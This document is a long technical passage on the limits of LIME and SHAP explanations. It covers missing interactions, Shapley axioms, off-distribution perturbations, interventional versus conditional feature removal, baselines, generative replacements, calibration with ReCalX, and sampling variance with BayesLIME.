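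### Properties that no patch contains

Ribeiro and colleagues also pointed out that no choice of patches can explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Suppose its score is the share of the picture that is sepia. If an entirely sepia picture is divided into ten equal patches, greying out any one of them lowers the score by 0.1, so LIME gives every patch a weight of 0.1. The surrogate fits every sample perfectly, but the explanation shows only that all parts of the photograph count equally, not that the score depends on colour.

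Ribeiro and colleagues suggested using LIME's own samples to estimate how faithful an explanation is, and showing users the estimate. It would rate this explanation as perfectly faithful, because the samples and the surrogate use the same patches. The estimate can reveal a surrogate that fits badly, but not a missing feature.

Black-box access is enough to test the effect of colour here, but the investigator has to think of testing it. They could then restore the photograph's natural colours, run the classifier again and see the score fall to 0. The first lender's case is different because nobody could change its estimate of ethnicity without changing the postcode.

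The toy model has the same gap between what queries could reveal and what the features allow. The previous section compared $z_2 z_3$ with $\min(z_2, z_3)$, which agree whenever each digit is 0 or 1. Suppose the features can take any value in between, as the brightness of a region can. With $z_1 = 1$ and the other two at 0.5, the product gives

$$0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.5,$$

while the minimum gives $0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. A single query separates the two programs, but LIME never makes it, because in its description a region is either fully present or fully absent. Dimming one region at a time wouldn't help either. As long as $z_3$ stays at 1, both expressions equal $z_2$, so the investigator has to dim both.

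### One score per feature

A summary can fail even when its features capture everything the model uses. Suppose an online shop's fraud check looks only at whether each address, billing and delivery, is at home (0) or abroad (1). It outputs 1, flagging the order, when exactly one address is abroad, which is the exclusive-or of the two features. Both addresses are abroad in the order to explain and at home in the baseline, so the check flags neither.

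If all four possible orders have equal weight, the best-fitting weighted sum gives both features zero weight and always predicts 0.5, which is off by 0.5 for every order. The Shapley values are also zero. Whichever address changes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then lowers it back to 0, so each has an average effect of zero. Yet the output depends only on these two addresses, and changing either one alone triggers the flag.

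Other settings give different scores, but the scores still don't reveal that the check compares the two addresses. With LIME's kernel width set to 1, both features get a weight of −0.46. The negative sign is correct near the input, since removing either feature raises the output. But the same surrogate predicts 1.07 for an order with both addresses at home, where the true output is 0. If the baseline is the average over the four possible orders, each feature has a Shapley value of −0.25.

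Kumar and colleagues trace the difficulty to an axiom called additivity. It belongs to a set of requirements, older than Lundberg and Lee's three properties, that also singles out Shapley values. Features with the same effect must get the same score, a feature with no effect must get zero, and if one model is the sum of two others, its scores must be the sums of theirs. The last requirement is additivity, which a game theory textbook they quote calls "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without it, one could divide the total equally among the features that have any effect, which would give each feature in the toy model 0.23. This equal split is uninformative for a model that adds up its features, because it ignores how much each one adds. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for models that multiply their features.

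Their example is a model that multiplies $d$ independent features, each with an average of zero. If any feature is missing, the model's average output is zero, so the average changes only when the last feature is added. Each feature comes last in $1/d$ of the orderings, so each scores $f(x)/d$, whatever its value. If two features have the values 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each scores 0.5. Equal scores are a defensible way to divide the credit, because neither feature changes the average output alone, but they don't help someone who wants to know which feature to change. Adding 1 to the smaller feature raises the output from 1 to 11, while adding 1 to the larger raises it only to 1.1.

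Shapley values can also mislead when a model has only one feature. Kumar and colleagues consider the score $2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1 in the population. The average score is 0, so someone with $x = 1$, who scores 2, gets a Shapley value of 2 for $x$. This positive value might encourage that person to increase $x$, but the score is highest at $x = 1$ and falls to 1 at $x = 2$.

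### Relevance and importance

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, go further and call Shapley values "fundamentally flawed" as explanations. They define relevance using minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction. As long as the features in such a set keep their values, the prediction stays the same however the other features change, and dropping any feature from the set would break this guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and otherwise irrelevant.

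The example has four binary features. The output is 1 only when $x_1$ is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. The input to explain is (0,0,0,0), where the output is 0. Keeping $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ at 0 guarantees that output whatever the value of $x_1$, and the guarantee fails if any of the three is allowed to vary. $x_1$ is therefore irrelevant. Yet when missing features are averaged over all their possible values, $x_1$ gets the largest score, 0.172, while the three relevant features get −0.120 each.

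The arithmetic is correct. Three of the sixteen possible inputs give an output of 1, and all three have $x_1 = 0$. Fixing $x_1$ at 0 therefore doubles the average output, from 3/16 to 3/8, which is why its score is positive. Marques-Silva and Huang reject the reply that the positive sign shows $x_1$ pushing against the prediction of 0, because $x_1$ plays no part in producing or changing the prediction. They are right that $x_1$ is no use to anyone trying to change the output. But a Shapley value measures a feature's effect on average outputs, while relevance concerns what guarantees one particular output. The example proves that the two can disagree. It shows that Shapley values are flawed only if relevance is the right meaning of importance.

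Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one of the sixteen possible inputs. Across all the functions and inputs, this happened in about 10% of cases, and an irrelevant feature had the top score in about 0.16%. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), shows that a relevant feature can score zero while an irrelevant one does not. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of variables. These results don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice, because trained models are not picked at random from all possible functions.

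### Adding interactions

The most direct remedy is to score pairs of features as well as single ones. For features $i$ and $j$, an interaction score averages the quantity

$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

over sets $S$ of the other features. It measures how much the effect of adding both differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the toy model, $z_2$ and $z_3$ have an interaction score of 0.4, and the pairs that include $z_1$ score zero. For the fraud check the calculation is $0 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -2$, so the two addresses, which each had a Shapley value of zero, now get a large score together.

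A surrogate can include products of features in the same way. With these products, it reproduces the toy model exactly and represents the fraud check as $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$.

Adding a term for every pair of words makes the surrogate much longer. A review with forty distinct words has 780 pairs, so the surrogate has 821 coefficients, including the intercept, and determining them takes at least that many queries. This defeats the purpose of LIME's limit on the number of features. Pairs may not be enough, since the headline classifier depends on three words together, and forty words make 9,880 triples. A surrogate with every possible combination can match any function of $d$ binary features, but it has $2^d$ terms, as many as there are entries in a complete table of the model's outputs.

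Interaction scores also depend on the simplified features. The product and the minimum both give $z_2$ and $z_3$ an interaction of 0.4, because the calculation uses only inputs where the two functions are equal.

### Nonlinear surrogates

Another remedy is to replace the weighted sum with a more flexible formula, which LIME's general definition allows. From a chosen family of formulas, LIME picks the one with the smallest sum of complexity and error in imitating the model near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues mentioned decision trees and lists of rules as possible families, although they used only weighted sums in their experiments. They suggested that the estimated error could guide the choice of family for each case.

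Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, introduced HF-LIME, which builds its surrogate from hinges. A hinge such as $\max(0, x - t)$ is zero up to the point $t$ and then rises in a straight line. Adding a few hinges can approximate a curve, and multiplying them can represent an interaction. Using a technique from an earlier method called LEMON, HF-LIME draws samples from a ball around the input instead of weighting them by distance, as LIME does. The samples are shifted numbers rather than patterns of present and absent features, so a sample can fall near $z_2 = z_3 = 0.5$, where the product and the minimum differ.

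Shrestha and colleagues compared the methods on five tables of data, three types of classifier and six kernel widths. For each surrogate they drew 50,000 new points around the input and measured the root mean square of the gap between its predicted probabilities and the classifier's. A few of their results show how much the errors vary:

| Data and classifier | Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
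|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Credit, naive Bayes | 0.5 | 0.381 | 0.277 | 0.118 |
| Credit, neural network | 1.0 | 0.269 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
| Breast cancer, neural network | 4.2 (LIME's default) | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |

On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. Much of that improvement came from the sampling, since LEMON still fits a weighted sum and its error was already 47% lower than LIME's. Adding the hinges brought the error 32% below LEMON's. LEMON did better than HF-LIME in 2 of the 90 settings, including the breast cancer example above, although the text of the paper describes HF-LIME as having the lowest error throughout. The comparison favours both newer methods because the test points came from the kind of ball that they, unlike LIME, had trained on.

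What the hinges cost in readability is less clear. Shrestha and colleagues claim that they are about as easy to interpret as linear regression, but they didn't test this with people. HF-LIME also turns the surrogate back into scores by adding up the coefficients of all the hinges that involve the same feature, which can erase the curve it has just fitted. Consider the score

$$2 - \max(0, x-1) - \max(0, 1-x),$$

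which, like the curve in Kumar and colleagues' example, peaks at $x = 1$. Both hinges have a coefficient of −1, so the feature gets a total of −2, and nobody could tell from that number that the score has a peak.

Other researchers have replaced the weighted sum with quadratic formulas or decision trees. A method called Sig-LIME uses random forests, a type of model that people use LIME to explain.

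### Is a simplified explanation false?

Readable explanations may be bound to be inaccurate if more accurate surrogates are harder to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they are, because a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, and nobody would then need the original. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, quotes her claim that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". Rudin recommends using readable models instead. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she proposes that nobody use a black box for a decision that deeply affects someone's life without first proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

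Rudin's argument works for an explanation that covers every input, because anyone who could write a neural network's whole behaviour as one readable formula could use the formula instead of the network. It doesn't work for local explanations. As long as $z_3$ stays at 1, the toy model is exactly $0.1 + 0.3z_1 + 0.4z_2$. This formula is simple, but it can't replace the model, because it is wrong when $z_2$ is 1 and $z_3$ is 0. A statement such as "removing $z_1$ lowers the output by 0.3" is also incomplete but not false. Rudin's argument does show that a readable explanation of a model too complex to read must leave something out. That matters for a refused applicant, who usually gets a short list of reasons with no account of where they stop being accurate.

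Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation needs to be accurate. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, holds that a scientific explanation has to be true, and concludes that current explanations of AI models are not comparable with scientific ones. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends the opposite view. He responds to what he calls the rationalization objection, that an explanation method probably doesn't give anyone much understanding of a model because it computes a different function and doesn't match the model's outputs perfectly. Fleisher accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows.

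Fleisher's main example is the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature as though its molecules never interacted. Real molecules do interact, yet learning the law helps students understand gases. Scientists call this kind of deliberate distortion an idealisation. Fleisher argues that LIME's surrogates are idealisations too. They are simple enough to follow, and they draw attention to what made no important difference by setting some features to zero or greying out parts of a picture. He doesn't claim that every LIME explanation succeeds, and he accepts that a useful one needs high fidelity.

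The comparison shows that an explanation can distort a model and still be useful, depending on what it distorts. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later dropped the assumption. The gas law is a better simplification because the interactions between molecules that it leaves out hardly affect the result at low pressure and high temperature. Physicists can confirm this by adding correction terms to the equation and checking that they are tiny. In the toy model, by contrast, the corresponding correction is $0.4\,z_2 z_3$, the largest term in the formula.

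Sullivan turns this contrast into tests. In one, removing the features an explanation treats as irrelevant must not change the decision. She knew of no experiment that had applied this test to LIME or SHAP, but it is easy to apply to the toy model. Suppose a user asks LIME for only one feature and all eight inputs have equal weight. LIME keeps $z_1$ and sets the weights of $z_2$ and $z_3$ to zero. With the first section's cut-off of 0.45, removing $z_1$ leaves the decision at yes, but removing either $z_2$ or $z_3$ changes it to no, so LIME's explanation fails the test. The Shapley values for the fraud check also fail, because both addresses score zero but removing either one triggers the flag.

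Sullivan also points out that physicists know where the gas law stops being accurate, while many people who receive an explanation of an AI decision know little about how the model works. Fleisher agrees that accuracy matters to these people. He writes that if a lender tells an applicant they were refused because of low income, low income had better be what drove the decision.

The result of Sullivan's removal test can depend on what replaces the removed feature. The fraud check flags the order if a domestic billing address replaces the foreign one, but not if another foreign address does.

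## What happens when perturbed inputs look unlike real data?

Removing a feature can also produce an input that could never occur. Suppose a lender's model uses age and years in work, and KernelSHAP is explaining the score of a 52-year-old who has worked for 30 years. To remove her age, KernelSHAP replaces it with another applicant's. If that applicant is 22, the model scores a 22-year-old with 30 years of work.

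An input is off-distribution if it is unlike the model's training data. A photograph with grey patches is off-distribution for a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, and a prompt with half its words masked may be off-distribution for a language model. Training adjusts a model to give good outputs on its training data, so two models can perform equally well on that data but give different outputs on off-distribution inputs. The lender's model still returns a score for the impossible applicant, and KernelSHAP averages that score with the others.

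In *POMELO*, Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026) measured how unusual LIME's altered images are, using celebrity portraits and a classifier that predicts hair colour. Their score rises with an image's distance from the training portraits in one of a neural network's last layers. Real portraits from outside the training set scored 413 on average. Portraits with greyed-out patches scored 611. Those with blacked-out patches scored 717, higher than a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, which scored 640.

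The black patches also biased the classifier towards predicting black hair. If LIME blacks out a blond person's hair, the output may show how the classifier responds to black hair rather than what it predicts when the hair is hidden. If the person's hair is already black, the patch changes the image little, so the hair could get a low score even if it determined the prediction.

Tables of numbers have the same problem. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues generated artificial data points with twenty features. In an ordinary point, all twenty are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In the outliers, which make up 1% of the points, the first five features are close to one of these values and the other fifteen are close to the opposite one. A standard program for detecting unusual data classified every point correctly, so a correct explanation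 of an outlier should give its five highest scores to the first five features.

Shapley values computed with replacements from randomly chosen data points failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The replacements caused these errors because mixing a point near 0 with a point near 1 breaks the pattern that ordinary points follow, so the method kept creating new outliers and averaging the program's response to them. Replacements that fitted the remaining features led to far fewer errors. Nobody explaining a real model can choose such replacements perfectly, but Frye and colleagues could because they had designed the data.

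### Two ways to fill in a removed feature

The two kinds of replacement correspond to two definitions of $v(S)$, the value that Shapley's formula assigns to a set $S$ of features that keep their real values. Write $x_S$ for those values and $X_{\bar S}$ for randomly drawn values of all the other features. Interventional removal draws them without regard to the features that stay:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] .$$

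Conditional removal draws them only from cases that match the features that stay:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] .$$

To remove the 52-year-old's age, the interventional method averages the model's score over the ages of all applicants, while the conditional method uses only the ages of applicants who have also worked for 30 years. Many papers call the interventional method "marginal" or "off-manifold" and the conditional method "observational" or "on-manifold". Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but KernelSHAP computes interventional ones.

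The difference is clearest when one feature duplicates another. Suppose $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and $x_2$ is always an exact copy of $x_1$. Both are 1 for half the population and −1 for the other half, so their mean is 0. For a person with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the two methods give these values:

| Features kept | Interventional $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
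| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional and conditional methods disagree only when $x_2$ alone is kept. The interventional method then draws $x_1$ from the whole population and gets an average output of 0. The conditional method uses only people with $x_2 = 1$, all of whom have $x_1 = 1$, and gets an average output of 1. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives interventional Shapley values of 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The conditional values are 0.5 each, so half the credit goes to a feature that the model ignores.

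The interventional method gets this answer by submitting pairs such as (1, −1), which never occur in the population. This is harmless here because $f$ ignores $x_2$. The model $6x_1 - 5x_2$ gives the same output as $f$ for every real person, because the two features are always equal, but its interventional Shapley values are 6 and −5. Its conditional values are still 0.5 each, because the conditional method never submits a pair on which the two models differ. Frye and colleagues prove that conditional Shapley values are the same for any two models that agree on all realistic data.

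### True to the model or true to the data?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a version of the copied-feature example to argue for interventional removal. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers someone enters into the model. Real people's ages and years in work rise together, but anyone with access to the model can change one number without changing the other. The entered numbers cause the output, so to find out what some of them contribute, an investigator should fix those and let the rest vary as they normally do, as the first formula does. On this view, KernelSHAP's shortcut was correct, and later attempts to bring it closer to Lundberg and Lee's definition made it worse.

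Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, where they defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its mean. Interventional values came closer to this target than conditional ones. But in a linear model this target is exactly the interventional Shapley value, so the experiments couldn't have favoured conditional values.

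In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) of Google report the same fault with conditional values. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements, of which it used only three. Conditional Shapley values gave credit to the other seven as well. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude from such scores that the model uses a feature it doesn't.

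Sundararajan and Najmi also showed how much conditional values depend on having enough similar data. Suppose no other applicant has exactly the same income, age or years in work as the one being explained. Once the method keeps any of her features, she is the only match in the data. The first feature in each ordering therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over all the orderings gives every feature the same score, whatever the model computes. The method can avoid this result by also matching applicants whose values are nearly the same, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the scores then depended on how close the values had to be.

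Frye and colleagues also object to interventional values on grounds of fairness. They trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when only the person's recorded sex was changed. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. Yet the interventional importance of sex fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks. Frye and colleagues conclude that interventional values can hide a bias that the model reproduces through other features.

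Both sides are right about their own example, because "does the model depend on sex?" can mean either whether changing the recorded sex would change the output or whether knowing someone's sex helps predict the output. The retrained network can pass a test for the first kind of dependence while still giving men and women very different predictions.

The two lenders from earlier show that this distinction doesn't settle whether a model uses ethnicity. An auditor could add each applicant's ethnicity to the features, even though neither model takes it as an input. Conditional Shapley values would give ethnicity credit for both lenders, since a minority applicant is more likely to live in postcode D. Interventional values would give it zero for both, although the first lender's model estimates ethnicity and uses that estimate to lower the score.

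In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) propose choosing the method to suit the purpose, and they test two cases. An applicant who wants a loan needs an explanation that is true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a disease cares less about a particular model than about patterns in the data.

For the first, they trained a model on records from the online lender LendingClub to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set them to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This outcome was also certain in advance, because their model was linear on the scale they measured, and in a linear model a feature's interventional Shapley value is exactly how much the output falls when that feature is set to its average.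 The test assumes an applicant can change one feature without affecting any other, which may be impossible in real life.

For the second, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response by summing those 40 and adding noise. They then fitted a type of linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because the conditional values also gave credit to genes the model had dropped. But interventional values did about as well when they were used with a different linear model, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

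Chen and colleagues consider interventional values the better choice for most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself. The field has not settled this. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy". *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for conditional values, objects that a model's outputs for implausible feature combinations have little practical relevance.

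A third approach uses knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), setting one feature also changes whatever it causes. If $x_1$ causes its copy $x_2$, then setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, and the Shapley values are 1 and 0. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, they are 0.5 each. The method therefore needs a correct account of which features cause which, and a mistake in it changes the scores even if every query to the model is accurate. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) calls this kind of removal "interventional", so the term can refer to two different calculations.

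### What the baseline leaves unexplained

Drawing replacements at random compares an applicant with a whole population. Using a fixed baseline compares them with one particular applicant, who may be real or invented. The applicant from postcode D with a high income scored 0.54 with both lenders, short of the 0.6 needed for approval. Three baselines give three explanations of that score:

| Baseline applicant | Baseline's score | Credit to postcode | Credit to income |
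|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode A, low income | 0.66 | −0.32 | +0.20 |
| Postcode A, high income | 0.86 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Postcode D, low income | 0.34 | 0 | +0.20 |

All three explanations are correct. The second explains why the applicant scored lower than someone with a similar income from postcode A, and the third explains why they scored higher than a poorer neighbour. A feature that already has its baseline value always gets an attribution of zero, so the postcode is missing from the third explanation even though it is the reason for the refusal.

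Sundararajan and Najmi see this as useful. They suggest explaining a refused loan with a baseline that keeps the applicant's own values for anything the applicant cannot change, such as age. The explanation then gives credit only to features the applicant could change. This is sensible for someone planning a new application, but if a lender treated the postcode as unchangeable, its explanation would omit the postcode's effect, which is what an applicant who suspects discrimination most needs to know. Sundararajan and Najmi accept that users must do extra work to choose a baseline and understand how the explanation depends on it.

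Averaging over the population avoids the choice of a single baseline, but it may not answer the applicant's question, which was why the score was below 0.6. If the average score is 0.50, the refused applicant's Shapley values add up to +0.04, the amount by which the score exceeds the average.

The average output also depends on how the method draws the replacement values. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that multiplies two features, which are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. If the method takes both replacements from the same data point, the average output is 0.5. If it draws each one separately, it gets a mixed pair half the time, and the average falls to 0.25. For the input (1,1), where the output is 1, the Shapley values must sum to 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

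### Reading an explanation as a fact about the world

An accurate explanation of a model can still give a false picture of the world the model describes. If a model predicts that hotel guests who mention breakfast will be satisfied, a correct explanation shows that the word "breakfast" raised the prediction, but not that serving a better breakfast would please more guests. The model may have learned a coincidence, or guests who mention breakfast may be happier for some other reason.

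Researchers often overlook the distinction between explaining a model and explaining the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that used them to explain a model. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. Some took the sign of a feature's score as the direction of its effect on an outcome. Others ranked the causes of customer behaviour by the size of their scores.

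Ragodos and colleagues tested such conclusions on simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features, so they knew each feature's true effect. SHAP and LIME scores were often wrong even about whether a feature raised or lowered the outcome, and they matched the true effects less well as the number of features grew. This happened even when the model predicted accurately and the features were independent, which makes interventional and conditional values the same.

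For SHAP, part of the reason is that a feature's Shapley value depends on the person's own value for that feature as well as on the feature's effect. If every extra 1,000 of income raises a credit score by 0.01, someone who earns 10,000 less than average gets a Shapley value of −0.1 for income, and someone who earns 10,000 more gets +0.1. A reader who saw only the first explanation might conclude that income lowers the score. Ragodos and colleagues found that dividing each Shapley value by the feature's distance from its average reduced the problem but didn't remove it. They recommend using these explanations only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

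Conditional values come closer to describing the data if the model is accurate. Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of those drugs and calculated how much accuracy each drug added on average. The results agreed with the original model's conditional values, so those values showed which drugs were most useful for predicting LSD use. However, they were not evidence that taking one of those drugs leads people to take LSD.

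### Generating realistic replacements

Outside a simulation, nobody knows the exact distribution that conditional removal needs, so researchers train another model to estimate it. Frye and colleagues tried a generative model that fills in the missing features and a network that predicts the explained model's average output directly from the remaining features. They measured the squared gap between each estimate and the model's output on the complete input. On images of handwritten digits, the error was 0.0448 with replacements from random data points, 0.0257 with the generative model and 0.0121 with the direct network. The direct network was more accurate on all four datasets, but researchers must retrain it for each model they want to explain.

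A low error shows that the network estimates the conditional average well, but that average may not answer the user's question. A generative model can also restore what the perturbation was meant to remove. If a patch hides a dog's face and the generator fills in another dog's face, the classifier's output hardly changes and the face gets a low importance score.

POMELO, introduced by Ademi and colleagues, applies generative models to LIME. It changes the whole portrait instead of covering patches. One version uses a normalizing flow, a network that can convert an image into a list of numbers and back without loss. This version moves the list part of the way towards a random one and converts the result into a new portrait. This changes every patch a little, so LIME's ones and zeros no longer apply. POMELO instead scores each patch from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the original, and fits LIME's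 weighted sum using those scores.

The new portraits scored 398 on Ademi and colleagues' measure of unusualness, and those from a second version based on a diffusion model scored 415. Real portraits scored 413. Making 1,000 images took about 5 seconds with the flow, 35 with the diffusion model, and 2 with LIME's usual patches. The resulting explanations also overlapped more with the areas that people had marked as relevant, though Ademi and colleagues note that this doesn't test whether the explanations capture how the classifier makes its decisions.

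An unrealistic image can score near 413 too. Portraits in which LIME had replaced patches with their average colour scored 423, though no real photograph looks like that. Training the generator also requires the classifier's training data or something similar, which someone with only black-box access may not have. If the generator seldom produces a certain kind of portrait, the explanation will show little about how the classifier treats such portraits.

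Using realistic images also brings back the problem with the copied feature. Ademi and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every blond celebrity has blue eyes. The generator would then always change hair and eyes together, and POMELO would highlight both, even if the classifier looked only at hair. They argue that this helps users find misleading correlations, and write that POMELO "explains the model and the underlying data distribution together". To test whether the classifier uses eye colour, a user would have to change the eyes alone, which would produce a portrait unlike any in the data.

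They also compared the methods on a common test of fidelity, which deletes the highest-scoring pixels and records how far the output falls. Each method tended to do best when the test filled in the deleted pixels the same way the method did, so the test has the same problem as the explanations it evaluates.

### Correcting the model's confidence

Another remedy keeps the altered inputs and corrects the model's outputs on them. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the images it labels "bee" with a probability of 0.9 should show a bee. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.95 probability of showing a bee, and 0.90 after a patch covers the insect. If only half of the covered images with a probability of 0.90 are photographs of bees, the calibrated probability is 0.50, and covering the insect should have lowered the output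 by 0.45. The uncorrected drop of 0.05 makes the patch appear to matter very little.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, worked out how such errors affect global explanations. They define the value of a set of features $S$ as the amount by which keeping those features reduces the model's average prediction error, compared with removing everything. With the usual measure of error for classifiers, they proved that

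$$v(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset) + I(f_S, Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S) ,$$

where $f_S$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ keep their values and $Y$ is the true class. The first term measures how far the output with everything removed is from the true frequencies of the classes, and it is the same for every $S$. The second is the information that $f_S$ carries about the true class, and the third is its calibration error. Informative features can therefore look worthless if the model is badly calibrated when the other features are missing.

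The usual way to calibrate a classifier is to divide its raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the classifier less confident. ReCalX, a method by Decker and colleagues, uses a different temperature depending on the share of features missing. To fit the temperatures, they took 200 labelled examples from each dataset and made ten altered copies of each at every level of removal.

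When images were perturbed with black patches, ReCalX reduced the largest calibration error of ResNet50, an image classifier, from 0.418 to 0.013. A single temperature fitted to intact images reduced it only to 0.181, and on another image classifier it raised the error from 0.262 to 0.306. ReCalX's gains varied more on tabular data. For example, it lowered the largest error of a network trained on credit data by only 6.9%.

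Decker and colleagues then checked whether the explanations had improved. On an electricity dataset, they deleted the top three features and retrained the model. Its error rose by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original one. This shows that the features ReCalX ranked highest held more information about the true answer, but the original model may not have relied on them. In the copied-feature example, deleting $x_1$ would not raise a retrained model's error, because the model could use $x_2$ instead. Explanations with ReCalX also changed less when Decker and colleagues slightly altered the images.

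ReCalX changes the classifier's confidence but never which class it ranks first. A classifier that mistakes a black patch for black hair will still do so, only with less confidence. ReCalX also applies the same correction to every input with the same share of features missing, so a portrait with its hair covered gets the same temperature as one with an equal area of background covered. The resulting explanation describes the corrected probabilities, so if a lender makes its decisions with the original ones, the explanation is of a slightly different model.

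For explanations of single predictions, Decker and colleagues proved only a loose bound on the average squared difference between a feature's actual score and the score a perfectly calibrated model would give it. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, this average is at most twice the largest calibration error plus $\sqrt{8 \log(1/\delta)}$. For 95% certainty, the second term alone is about 4.9. Shapley values for a predicted probability always lie between −1 and 1, so the average squared difference can never exceed 4, however badly calibrated the model is.

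## Why do explanations of the same prediction differ?

Two explanations of the same prediction from the same model can rank its features differently. They may use different baselines, or they may differ by chance, because most methods query the model on only a random sample of the possible altered inputs. A method's settings also affect its scores, and two methods can summarise the same outputs differently. Making more queries reduces only the differences caused by random sampling.

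### Random samples

A review with forty distinct words has about a trillion subsets of words, of which LIME might sample 5,000. A second run samples a different 5,000 and fits a slightly different surrogate. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts. For one post about encryption, LIME kept selecting the words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For posts about Christianity and atheism, the selected words could change from run to run.

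Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, worked out roughly how much a score varies. If each sample keeps each feature with a probability of one half, then after $N$ samples

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) \approx \frac{4 s^2}{\bar\pi N} ,$$

where $s^2$ is the surrogate's mean squared error, weighted by LIME's kernel, and $\bar\pi$ is the average weight of a sample. The standard deviation is the square root of this, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

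In the toy model, the surrogate fitted with equal weights is off by 0.1 on every input, so $s^2 = 0.01$ and the standard deviation is $0.2/\sqrt{N}$. With 100 queries, about 95% of runs would give $z_2$ a score within 0.04 of its true value of 0.2. With 1,600 queries, the same share would be within 0.01. If the model were a plain sum, the surrogate would fit it exactly, $s^2$ would be zero and every run would give the same scores. The noise therefore depends on both the number of queries and how badly the surrogate fits.

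Even a very small error can change a ranking. The features $z_2$ and $z_3$ have equal true scores, so each is equally likely to rank higher in a random sample of any size.

### An interval around each score

Slack and colleagues used the same reasoning to build BayesLIME, which gives each score an interval that should contain it with 95% probability. The middle of the interval is LIME's usual score. To calculate the interval, BayesLIME treats the gap between the surrogate and the model as random error and allows more error for samples far from the input. BayesSHAP does the same for KernelSHAP.

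Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by calculating them from 100 samples and checking how often they contained the score from 10,000 samples. Across thirteen tests on tables and images, BayesLIME's intervals contained that score between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time, close to the intended 95%. BayesSHAP's range was wider, from 87.9% to 98.4%.

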